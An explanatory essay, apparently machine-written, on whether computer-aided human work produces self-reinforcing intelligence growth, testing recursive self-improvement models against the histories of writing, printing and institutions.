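# Whether augmenting humans with computers produces self-reinforcing intelligence growth, compared with writing and institutions

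## What self-reinforcing growth means and how to test for it

A cognitive technology is a tool or practice that extends what people can remember, work out or coordinate, such as writing, arithmetic, the card index or the search engine. Engineers are much less capable without paper, reference tables or software, so any measure of their ability has to include these tools. The sensible unit to measure is the human-machine system, which means people together with the tools, methods and training they think with.

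Some of the work people do on computers is making better computers and software. This led to the claim that improving the machine makes its users better at improving it, so the gains should compound like interest. The claim goes back to Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory built the first computer mouse. In a weak form it is close to a truism. The strength of the feedback loop matters a great deal, but people use "self-reinforcing" for everything from a negligible effect to runaway growth.

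The runaway version of self-reinforcing growth dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Many people have since questioned that certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defends a version of the thesis but still treats it as an open quantitative question.

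A made-up example shows the gap in Good's argument. Suppose the first machine is 10 units above the best human designer, the machine it designs is 5 units above that, the next is 2.5 units higher again, and each later gain is half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none ever gets more than 20 units above the best human designer. An explosion requires a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same reply in economic terms, arguing that Good's conclusion can fail if ideas get harder to find or if some part of the process does not speed up.

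### Three claims under one name

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process whose improvements help produce its next improvements, but the term has no settled meaning. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that some writers use it for any feedback, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for growth that needs no people. Apart from whether people are needed, there are three claims about growth to test, and each needs its own evidence.

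The weakest meaning of self-reinforcing growth is that gains feed back at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips running better chip-design software, which in turn helps design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues think most technologies arguably have some feedback of this sort, so it is easy to find a loop, and we learn little from finding one.

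A stronger claim is that constant effort produces exponential growth, meaning that the same number of people with the same budget achieve the same percentage improvement every year. The strongest claim is that growth accelerates, so that the yearly percentage rises even with constant effort.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models capability, A, as rising at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount each year and there is no feedback. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Values between 0 and 1 cause confusion because capability speeds up its own growth, yet its percentage growth rate falls. If r is one half, for example, capability rises forever and by more each year, but by the time it has risen a hundredfold,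 its yearly percentage growth has dropped to a tenth of what it was at the start.

The economist Robin Hanson made this point to Yudkowsky in late 2008, in the exchange of blog posts known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson said that if "recursive" means accelerating growth, one has to show that a given case really is recursive. If it means a ring of growth factors, each encouraging the next, one has to show that the ring produces acceleration, and many do not. Yudkowsky accepted that loops can be too weak to matter. He gave the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays every year, and claims to have harnessed the power of compound interest. The friend's annual earnings rise to $100,500 and stay there. A one-time gain like this raises the level without changing the speed of later improvement.

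### The arithmetic of a weak loop

Suppose an improvement of size g makes possible a second improvement k times as large, which makes possible a third, k times as large again. The total gain is g + gk + gk² and so on, where k is the feedback ratio. If k is below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − k), which is twice the original gain when k is 0.5 and ten times the original gain when k is 0.9. If k is 1, the total grows without limit. That growth is linear if the gains are equal in fixed units and exponential if they are equal in percentages.

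Yudkowsky's best illustration is the compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own source code. With an ordinary optimising compiler, this produces the same compiler running faster. A second pass changes nothing, because the faster version applies the same rules, so k is 0.

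But suppose that the compiler searches for speed-ups and runs out of time before it has tried them all. A faster copy would get further through the search. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second pass does 20% more searching. On the generous assumption that speed gains grow in proportion to searching, the second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third brings it to 24.8%. The formula puts the ceiling at 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. The compiler does improve its own ability to improve itself, but all the passes after the first add only five percentage points in total.

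Loops with k below 1 can still matter. If k is 0.9, the same first gain of 20% eventually adds up to 200%. After ten rounds, the system has collected only about two thirds of that total. Somebody watching those rounds would see each gain help produce the next, and would have a hard time telling from the curve that a ceiling was coming.

### When each step is harder than the last

The k in the compiler example compares one gain with the next as though the work were equally hard each time, but in most fields it gets harder. Drawing on earlier measurements in industries from farming to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is well below 1 in all of them, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because growing staffs and budgets may have kept the growth steady.

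Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings rising difficulty into the ratio. He wrote the model for AI research, but the system he describes may include human researchers, their laboratory and their review procedures, which makes it a human-machine system in the sense used here. Like an epidemiologist he works with a reproduction number, R, above which gains amplify and below which they fade, the dividing line being 1:

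R = χa/σ

The letter a stands for how much a small improvement in capability would raise the productivity of further research without losses or delays. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after some of the new work fails its tests, waits for a reviewer or never makes it into the next version of the tool. σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability rises.

In an invented example, a team improves its software by 1%, which could make its further research 0.8% more productive. Half of that gain survives the pipeline, leaving 0.4%. Easy improvements are running out, so the same 1% advance also makes the next step 0.5% harder. R is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and progress slows. If the team then reorganises its testing so that three quarters of the gain survives, the useful part rises to 0.6% and R to 1.2. R rises here without the software becoming more capable, so it can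 cross 1 at any level of capability.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by a different method. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities of the links around a loop to get the loop's strength, then add the strengths if there are several loops. Their basic model of AI research has two loops. Better algorithms make the next algorithm easier or harder to find, and they also make the AI more capable, which helps with the search. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises. If it is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. The sum can be rearranged as a ratio, the strength of the feedback divided by the effect of rising difficulty.

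Fast progress does not prove that Burtsev's ratio R exceeds 1. In his basic model, doubling the staff makes capability rise faster, but the help and the hardening both arrive twice as fast, so R stays the same. His simulations use numbers he chose for illustration. With no feedback, the simulated field takes 24 years to get halfway to its limit and 96 years to get four fifths of the way. Weak feedback cuts these times to about 21 and 74 years, a large saving even though R never rises above about 0.18. In another run, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before the halfway mark, and the times are about 13 and 25 years. Telling such cases apart requires estimates of a, χ and σ over successive cycles, and Burtsev says there are no direct estimates of a or σ yet. For now, the formula is useful for sorting evidence but not for measurement.

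Nor does R, once above 1, have to stay there. If a field has some limit that its present methods cannot pass, σ grows without bound as the limit comes near, and R sinks towards 0. A new method can move the limit and start another episode. (Burtsev also shows that a group of organisations learning from one another can be above 1 when no member is.)

Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes much the same test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), but in a form that is easier to quantify. He asks whether the improved system can make the next comparable improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, where "comparable" means an equal step up from where the system stands now. A student today can reproduce in an afternoon a result that took a laboratory years a century ago, but this shows how much the student inherited, not whether this year's advance is easier than last year's. Sunehag also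 gives a second reason to distrust speed. Writing, printing and computer networks let more people contribute at once and spare them from repeating one another's work, so progress can speed up even while each comparable advance takes more total work.

### How long a cycle takes

Each turn of the loop takes time, because people must finish, test, distribute and learn to use an improved tool before it can help with the next one. Burtsev calls this delay τ (tau) and finds that an amplifying gain cannot grow faster than a rate of about ln R/τ, however much research the system gets through. If R is 2 and a cycle takes half a year, the extra gain doubles every half year at best. If R is 1.1, doubling takes at least three and a half years or so. If the cycle also lengthens to two years, doubling takes more than fourteen years, and much else will have changed in most organisations by then.

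The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in December 1942, shows the effect of delay in a case where physicists know all the quantities. Yudkowsky uses it to explain the threshold, while warning that uranium is not intelligent. In Fermi's pile, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it climb and shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of the fission fragments. Without these delayed neutrons, the ratio would have been 0.9946. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the same ratio of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

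Ord argues that the equation with r above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date only because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain were put to use immediately. In reality, improvement happens in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, no growth rule can reach infinity by then. Reaching it would require the steps to get shorter quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which artificial researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many are complete by the end of the fourth year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could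 shorten cycles without limit. Growth can still be faster than exponential with cycles of fixed length, which would be enough to matter.

### The part that stays slow

The third thing that holds loops back is a bottleneck, a part of the process that does not speed up and so limits the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard rule for computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up half the work can make the whole at most twice as fast, even if that half becomes instant, because the other half takes as long as before. For nine tenths of the work, the limit is ten times.

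For a feedback loop, how speed approaches its ceiling matters more than how high the ceiling is. If a tool handles half the work, doubling its speed makes the whole job 33% faster, and the next three doublings add 20%, 11% and 6%. Each doubling is as large an achievement as the one before, but gives the tool's builders less help with the next. In Burtsev's terms, *a* is shrinking, and *R* shrinks with it. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a growth spurt, in which progress on the easy component speeds up and then stalls unless something also speeds up the other component.

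A tool can improve by getting faster or by covering more of the work, and only the second raises the ceiling. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines efficiency as output per unit of computing on the tasks AI already does, and capability as the share of tasks it can do. A growth model that includes only efficiency implies that enough first-year computer science students, working together, would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and hardly anybody believes that.

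Augmentation means improving a tool that people still use to do the work themselves, while automation means handing over a task so that no person does it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company's account of its own research, describes coding moving from augmentation to automation. Staff wrote their code on laptops until 2023, then began copying snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited files on their own. As long as every task involves a person, the time that person spends reading and deciding belongs to the slow part, and p cannot get close to 1. Automating a task removes the person from it, and the bottleneck moves to the tasks that still need someone.

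Sunehag therefore counts human work and machine work separately. When the two can overlap completely, a cycle lasts as long as the slower one. Suppose an improvement needs ten weeks of human work and three weeks of computing, so the cycle takes ten weeks. If better tools cut the human work to two weeks but increase the computing to five, the cycle takes five weeks. Saving more human time then won't shorten the cycle until the computing gets faster.

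A team of people can pass most of its gains on to the next round if it checks and adopts new work quickly, while χ will be low in a fully automated workshop whose output keeps failing inspection, so automation is not the test. Automation does change which part of the process stays fixed. In the case Yudkowsky sets out for an intelligence explosion, that part has always been the brain, because people reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in many things but never in larger brains or faster neurons. He attributes to Hanson the rival view that clever people reinvesting what they earn have produced roughly exponential growth for many decades, and that nothing about silicon means the future must be different.

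Arguments of this kind are hard to settle in general, but easier to make progress on one case at a time. Four questions are the most useful for examining each case.

1. What improved, and by how much? The measure has to be a task that stayed the same while the tool changed.
2. Did that improvement help to make the next one? It is not enough that the next one came sooner, since more people or more money can bring that about. The useful evidence is that an equal step took less work.
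3. How long did one cycle take, from a better tool to the still better tool that people made with it? A loop that closes once in a generation may be above 1 and leave hardly a trace in the records.
4. What stayed fixed? It may be the brain, the working day, the cost of an experiment or the speed at which a profession changes its habits, and its share of the work sets a ceiling on everything else.

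## Writing and printing

Writing began as bookkeeping. The oldest known tablets come from Uruk, a city in southern Mesopotamia (now Iraq), where officials started keeping records on clay around 3300 BC. About 85% of the several thousand early tablets are accounts of grain, beer, livestock, land and workers. Most of the others are word lists that trainee scribes copied out. The scribes left out most of the grammar of their spoken language, because an official checking a delivery needed the number and the goods and could supply the verb himself. Stories, hymns and proverbs do not appear on clay until about 2600 BC.

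The accounts probably grew out of an older way of counting. People in the Near East had used small clay tokens since about 8000 BC, and the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that each shape stood for a kind of goods, such as a measure of grain. In the fourth millennium BC, accountants began sealing tokens inside hollow clay balls to prevent tampering. A sealed ball hid its contents, so they pressed marks into the wet surface to show what was inside. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and a flat tablet could replace the ball. Specialists find this explanation convincing for the number signs, but many doubt Schmandt-Besserat's further claim that the word signs also copy token shapes.

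A ledger preserves the record of a debt after its witnesses have forgotten it. Writing also lets people inspect their own reasoning. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 296 in their heads, because they would have to remember one partial product while working out the next. A twelve-year-old can do it on paper and, if the answer is wrong, find the mistake the next day. Readers can check an argument in the same way, by putting two passages side by side to see whether they conflict. Engelbart later ranked the computer as the next stage after this kind of work with pencil and paper. Writing lets people learn from long-dead writers and deal with one another without meeting. In a 1964 letter, a man in Liberia asks an acquaintance in another town for $40 of credit to finish paying the men who sawed his timber.

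In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. He may have been right about learners without a text at hand, but a learner and a text together can do things that neither could do alone. Whether reading also changes the learner matters because Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion treats the brain as the part that has always stayed fixed. If learning to read made people better reasoners even without a text, writing had already begun to ease that constraint five thousand years ago.

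### Did literacy change thought itself?

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in their 1963 essay *The Consequences of Literacy* that writing changed how people reason. They thought that people without writing unknowingly revise the past to fit the present. Their example was Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. When British officials wrote down its founding story around 1900, the founder had seven sons, who had ruled its seven divisions. Two of the divisions later disappeared, and when scholars recorded the story again about sixty years later, the founder had five sons. Only the British record showed that the story had changed. People with conflicting records have to ask which one is right, and Goody and Watt traced critical history and formal logic to the spread of alphabetic writing in ancient Greece.

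Goody's *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) put more weight on simple devices such as lists and tables. Anyone who writes one list of fruits and another of vegetables has to decide where the tomato goes, a question that seldom comes up in conversation. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, made the strongest claim in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), where he argued that writing restructures consciousness, so that literate people think differently even when they are talking.

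Ong relied heavily on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears were there. One illiterate man replied that he had only ever seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. People with a little schooling gave the expected answer. But Luria's literate subjects had been to classes, which give people practice at answering odd questions from strangers. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, found the same flaw in the laboratory evidence of their own time. Patricia Greenfield, for example, had shown that Wolof children in Senegal who attended school sorted pictures more flexibly, and explained their sorting better, than children who did not. The difference might be an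 effect of reading or of anything else that happens in a school.

The Vai, a mostly Muslim people on the north-west coast of Liberia, offered a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. One of them had invented a syllabic script for their language in the 1830s, and people had passed it on ever since without schools or professional teachers. In the 1970s between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read it. *An Ethnography of Literacy in A Vai Town* (Smith, 1978) describes a first visit in January 1973, when the researchers met rice farmers and craftsmen who read the Vai script, and others who also read Arabic or English. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare, within one people, those who read nothing, those who read only the local script and those who had been to school. They had Luria's expedition in mind when they planned the work, according to Spinuzzi's (2018) review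 of *The Psychology of Literacy*, their 1981 book about it.

They first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those on which other psychologists had based their claims about literacy. Scores rose with years of schooling, but none of these measures showed a significant difference between readers of the Vai script and people who could not read.

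Scribner and Cole next tested a narrower idea, that learning to write teaches people to analyse language. They asked people to distinguish a thing's name from the thing itself, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, reason from the premises of a syllogism and define words. People literate in Vai did slightly better on a few of these tasks, such as explaining the grammatical error. But a person's score on one task barely predicted their score on another, which makes it unlikely that literacy improves one general ability behind all these tasks.

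After a year of this, they reversed their method and started from what people did with the script. Men wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. They also kept business accounts and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals, so that the family could repay them. To test letter-writing skills, the researchers taught people a simple two-player racing board game, then asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it and to dictate a letter explaining it to someone far away. The script readers were far better at both. They gave more information and nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, just as a proper Vai letter begins with a statement of its purpose.

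Reading the script takes a different skill. It leaves out the tones that distinguish many Vai words, and it has no spaces, so a reader says the syllables aloud in various ways until they form words. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences with pauses either between words or between syllables, and asked listeners to repeat and understand them. Script readers had no advantage when the pauses came between words, but when they came between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including less experienced readers. The 1981 book also reports that men who had memorised the Qur'an in Arabic were better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time, which is roughly how they had learned the Qur'an, but no better on other memory tests.

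The gains were real but about as narrow as the practice that produced them, and on every task some people who could not read did as well as those who could. This is strong evidence against Ong's version of the claim, because a man could read and write for decades and still handle abstract puzzles no differently from his illiterate neighbour. It is weaker evidence against Goody's, because the Vai had no libraries or textbooks and used their script for only a few purposes. Scribner and Cole expected broader effects where people use writing for many kinds of task. Goody later replied that his claim had always been historical, about what a society can do after generations of accumulating texts, and that testing individuals could not refute it.

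### What reading does to the brain

Brain imaging has since confirmed that learning to read changes the brain, but in ways that fit the Vai results. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had not gone to school as children but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school. The adults who learned to read without childhood schooling let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, much as the Vai had.

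The better people read, the more strongly a patch of the left visual cortex called the visual word form area responded to strings of letters. Written sentences also activated most of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech, so people could reach the language system through sight as well as hearing. In a region that processes speech sounds, the response to spoken sentences was about twice as strong in readers as in people who could not read. Nearly all these effects also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. The response to letters was a one-time gain in the terms used here, because it rose steeply as people gained modest reading skill and then levelled off, with no further increase in people who had years more practice.

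Dehaene and colleagues also found that readers responded less to faces at the site that came to specialise in letters, a possible sign that reading had displaced them. Later studies have mostly failed to find such a loss. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times around their first year of school. The letter area appeared within months, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely stable. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, studied a larger group of adults, from completely illiterate to highly literate, and found no damage to the areas for faces, houses or tools. The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024), in which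 five-year-olds were randomly assigned lessons in either reading or spoken language. The reading lessons changed the visual cortex differently from the language lessons, but with no clear trade-off between words and other images.

These studies measured responses to letters, faces and speech, but a stronger response does not prove better reasoning. A few others tested ability directly. According to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* (2020), a comparison of readers and non-readers with and without schooling found that literacy itself improved working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* (2025) reports that illiterate older adults in India scored lower in every area tested. The sample averaged less than a year of schooling, so lack of schooling can't explain much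 of that gap, but poverty and the kinds of work open to people who cannot read might.

The largest recent effect comes from a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026), in *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, read two short stories to 41 Turkish women who could read little or nothing and 35 who read fluently. In one story, a mother buys her son a puppy but tells him the present is a toy, and he finds the puppy without her knowing. The women had to work out what the mother would say her son was expecting. The fluent readers scored 80% and the other group 39%, and reading speed accounted for 49% of the variation. But the fluent readers had an average of 17 years of education. The other group also correctly answered only 46% of factual questions about the stories, such as what the mother had bought, against 95% for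 the fluent readers, though these questions require no insight into anyone's beliefs. Much of the gap may therefore come from being used to following a story to answer questions about it, which schools teach.

Literacy seems to improve how people perceive print and speech, and it may enlarge working memory somewhat. There is no good evidence that it makes people better general reasoners when they are not working with a text. Most of writing's contribution to any self-reinforcing growth in intelligence must therefore come from people working with texts and from the societies that preserve them.

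### Writing and the size of states

If Goody was right that the effects build up in societies, they should show in the historical record. Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for them in Seshat, a database in which researchers code past societies century by century from historical and archaeological evidence. They used 285 polities (self-governing political units, from chiefdoms to empires) in 30 regions, up to just before each region's industrial revolution. An earlier Seshat team had condensed 51 variables into nine measures. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five describe writing, texts, money and similar matters, or combine these with scale.

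Size and record-keeping mostly rise together, so Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many overlapping measures with a few combined scores. The first score, which rises when all the measures rise together, accounts for about 77% of the variation. The second accounts for about 6%, and is high for polities whose writing and money are advanced for their size and low for large polities that keep poor records.

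The second score falls, rises and falls again as the first one increases. Small polities grow mainly in size, with little change in how they handle information. After a point that Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing, texts and money develop quickly relative to size. After a second point, the Information Threshold, growth is again mainly in size. They suggest that polities without good records reach a size at which they struggle to grow further, and that better records allow them to continue growing. One of their examples is the Kansai region of Japan, which was just below the Information Threshold around AD 400 and past it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a palace, a written law code and a script modelled on Chinese.

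Cause and effect are hard to establish from these results. Shin and colleagues located the thresholds mainly by inspecting plots of 414 data points, typically a century apart, from a database they describe as still quite small. At that spacing, nobody can tell whether a kingdom adopted writing and then grew, or grew and then needed writing. They think that growth in size usually came first, and trade or war with neighbours could have driven both growth and writing. The scoring may also partly explain the shape of the last stretch, since a state that already has a script, books and coins can gain little more on those measures but can always get bigger.

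The Americas are a harder case. Of the six American regions in the sample, only the one around Cuzco, the Inca capital, passed the upper threshold, and its information score was very low. The Inca ruled millions of people without a script, keeping records on knotted cords called quipus. Shin and colleagues treat this as a partial exception and argue that most American societies stayed too small to need writing, probably because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. The sample leaves out the Maya, who had a full writing system, and the Aztecs.

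Even on a generous reading, the feedback loop is between records and the size of states. Better records allowed larger states, and larger states had more use for records. This could have helped improve writing if larger states also had more scribes with time to experiment, but Shin and colleagues did not test for that. The pattern they found looks more like the removal of a bottleneck, after which growth continued while information tools changed relatively little.

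### What the printing press did for cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and the price of books fell by two thirds over the next fifty years. Economists nevertheless found no evidence that printing affected national productivity or income. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at individual cities instead. He identified 205 European cities that had a press by 1500, about 11% of the historic cities in the countries where printing had arrived. Since there are hardly any income figures for cities of that period, he used population growth as a sign of prosperity.

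In the simplest comparison, cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities without them. Printers might have picked cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar compared cities of similar size, allowing for ports, navigable rivers, universities, royal courts and the freedom of their political institutions. The advantage stayed at about 20 percentage points. He also found that in the century before printing could have had much effect, the cities that later got presses had not grown faster than the others by a statistically significant margin.

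The last stage relies on a trade secret, the precise mix of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast durable type, which few people outside Gutenberg's circle knew. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg and his partners or from their former apprentices. They spread out from Mainz, so cities closer to it were more likely to get a press early, but distance from Mainz had not predicted city growth before 1500. Dittmar used this distance as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that affects who gets the technology and affects the outcome only through it. The estimated growth advantage for cities with presses was 78 percentage points. He found no reliable effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

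Dittmar estimates that cities that adopted printing early grew 60% faster than similar cities. His estimates imply that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century. The 68% figure relies on the Mainz estimate, whose margin of error runs from almost no effect to more than a tripling of population. Deaths exceeded births in cities of the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and some of the growth in printing cities may have come at the expense of other places. Dittmar argues that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, but population figures cannot show that Europe as a whole became richer.

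The advantage was concentrated in ports. Among port cities, those with presses grew to about four times the size they would otherwise have reached, although only 16 such cities are in that comparison. In cities without a port, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. This fits Dittmar's explanation that presses helped cities grow by spreading useful skills. The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, taught merchants to calculate, and Luca Pacioli published a description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Hundreds of manuals for merchants followed. Print therefore spread a later form of accounting, which was the first use of writing.

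In Dittmar's estimates for all cities, the early adopters' lead was about 21% by 1600, 30% by 1700 and 35% by 1800. Most of the lead came in the first century and each later century added less, which fits a one-time gain better than self-reinforcing growth. The comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown, because many of the other cities acquired presses after 1500 and began to catch up. Wars, some of them fuelled by printed religious propaganda, also did serious damage to printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands.

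### Did writing improve writing?

Dittmar reports that printing technology was much the same in 1800 as in 1500. One set of Dutch book prices he cites fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, or about 2.2% a year, then by half over the next three centuries, or about 0.23% a year. A strong loop, in which printers used cheap books to learn how to make books cheaper still, would have made prices fall faster over time. Something like this loop did occur once. Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, printed in 1540, contained the first known published instructions for casting type. Any literate metalworker could then learn what Gutenberg's apprentices had kept to themselves, and being near Mainz no longer helped a city get a press. But this helped presses spread more than it helped anyone improve them.

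Over a longer period, the main steps in the technology of writing look like this, with rounded dates.

| Step | Place and date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on clay | Uruk, 3300 BC | – |
| Alphabet | Egypt and Sinai, 1850 BC | 1,450 |
| Letters for vowels | Greece, 800 BC | 1,050 |
| Paper | China, AD 100 | 900 |
| Spaces between words | Ireland, 700 | 600 |
| Alphabetical index | France and England, 1230 | 530 |
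| Printing with metal type in Europe | Mainz, 1450 | 220 |
| Steam-powered press | London, 1814 | 360 |

The average gap between steps up to Gutenberg is about 790 years. Not every step used the one before. The people who made the first alphabet spoke a Semitic language and borrowed shapes from Egyptian hieroglyphs, which some Egyptologists think they could not read. Paper did not depend on the alphabet, since Chinese officials wanted a surface cheaper than silk and lighter than bamboo. The alphabetical index is a better example of feedback. It needed an alphabet with a fixed order, books with pages to turn to instead of scrolls, and more text than a scholar could remember. Dominican friars in Paris had all of these in the 1230s, when they compiled an index to the words of the Bible. Printing needed paper, because a single Gutenberg Bible on parchment took the skins of about 170 calves. Printing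 also improved the index, because every copy of an edition has the same words on the same page, so one list of page numbers works for all of them.

The gaps also get shorter until 1450, but this apparent acceleration comes partly from the choice of steps and more from population growth. Adding the movable type that Bi Sheng made in China in the 1040s, or leaving out word spacing, changes the pattern. The world had perhaps 15 million people when Uruk's officials began to write and about 400 million in Gutenberg's day, and on the collective brain view inventions come mainly from the size and connectedness of a population. The alphabet came something like 30 billion person-years after the first tablets, and printing came around 80 billion after the index. This comparison is crude, because the steps are not equal in size and most of those people never saw a written page. But literate people were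 a larger share of the population in the later period, so counting only them would make the difference bigger. There is no sign here that each step took less work than the last.

Inventions took a long time to come into use. Paper reached the Islamic cities of Spain and Sicily in the tenth century, about 900 years after its traditional date of invention, and mills spread into Germany only between 1390 and 1450, so Gutenberg could hardly have built a printing business much earlier. By Burtsev's rule for cycle times, a gain with a reproduction number of 2 and a cycle of 800 years doubles every 800 years at best, or less than 0.1% growth a year. With a reproduction number of 1.1, doubling takes about 5,800 years, which is longer than writing has existed. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether writing was a weak amplifying loop or a fading one.

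On 29 November 1814 *The Times* of London printed an issue on Friedrich Koenig's steam press, which made about 1,100 impressions an hour, against roughly 250 on a traditional hand press. Koenig was a trained printer, but the steam engine and precise metalworking he needed came from mining and manufacturing. Engineers in those trades had learned partly from books and partly from one another in workshops, and no one knows how much print contributed. If this counts as writing improving writing, the improvement depended on most of the British economy and came more than three and a half centuries after Gutenberg.

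## Institutions and group knowledge

Most products, like Koenig's press, depend on knowledge spread across many people. Much of that knowledge survives because of institutions, which are organisations and sets of rules that continue when their members leave, such as guilds, universities, courts and companies. A group that works through institutions can know and do far more than its cleverest member. Such groups may also get better at improving themselves, and the evidence on this goes back to long before computers.

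### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare people in a society to neurons in a brain, where no single neuron has a thought. They argue that inventions come from luck, small improvements and combining ideas that different people already had, rather than from lone geniuses. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan sold theirs. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, after both had read Thomas Malthus on population and travelled among islands. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release about the work, Muthukrishna said: "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart." The examples are hand-picked, and Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they know of no systematic analysis of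 a random set of inventions.

Henrich, an anthropologist, had worked out in 2004 why numbers might matter. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies are worse than the original, and a typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount L. But learners vary, by a spread s, so now and then one of them surpasses the teacher and becomes the teacher of the next generation. The best of a thousand learners will probably be better than the best of ten. With the distribution that Henrich chose, the average skill of a group with N learners changes in each generation by

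s × (ln N + 0.58) − L

where ln is the natural logarithm. If L is seven times s, skill rises in groups of more than about 600 learners and falls in smaller ones. For a harder craft, where L is nine times s, the dividing line is about 4,500. A group that shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000 should therefore lose the harder craft and keep the easier one.

Each generation's progress rises only with the logarithm of group size, N, so doubling the group from 1,000 to 2,000 adds the same amount as doubling it from one million to two million. The model also has no feedback, because N is set from outside and better skills do not bring in more learners.

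### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and a few thousand people lived there without outside contact until Europeans came. The economist Michael Kremer also uses the case in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He writes that the Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and had stopped making the bone tools their ancestors used. He also says they could not make fire, but historians dispute this. On Henrich's account, the island had too few learners to keep replacing its best craftsmen with equally good ones.

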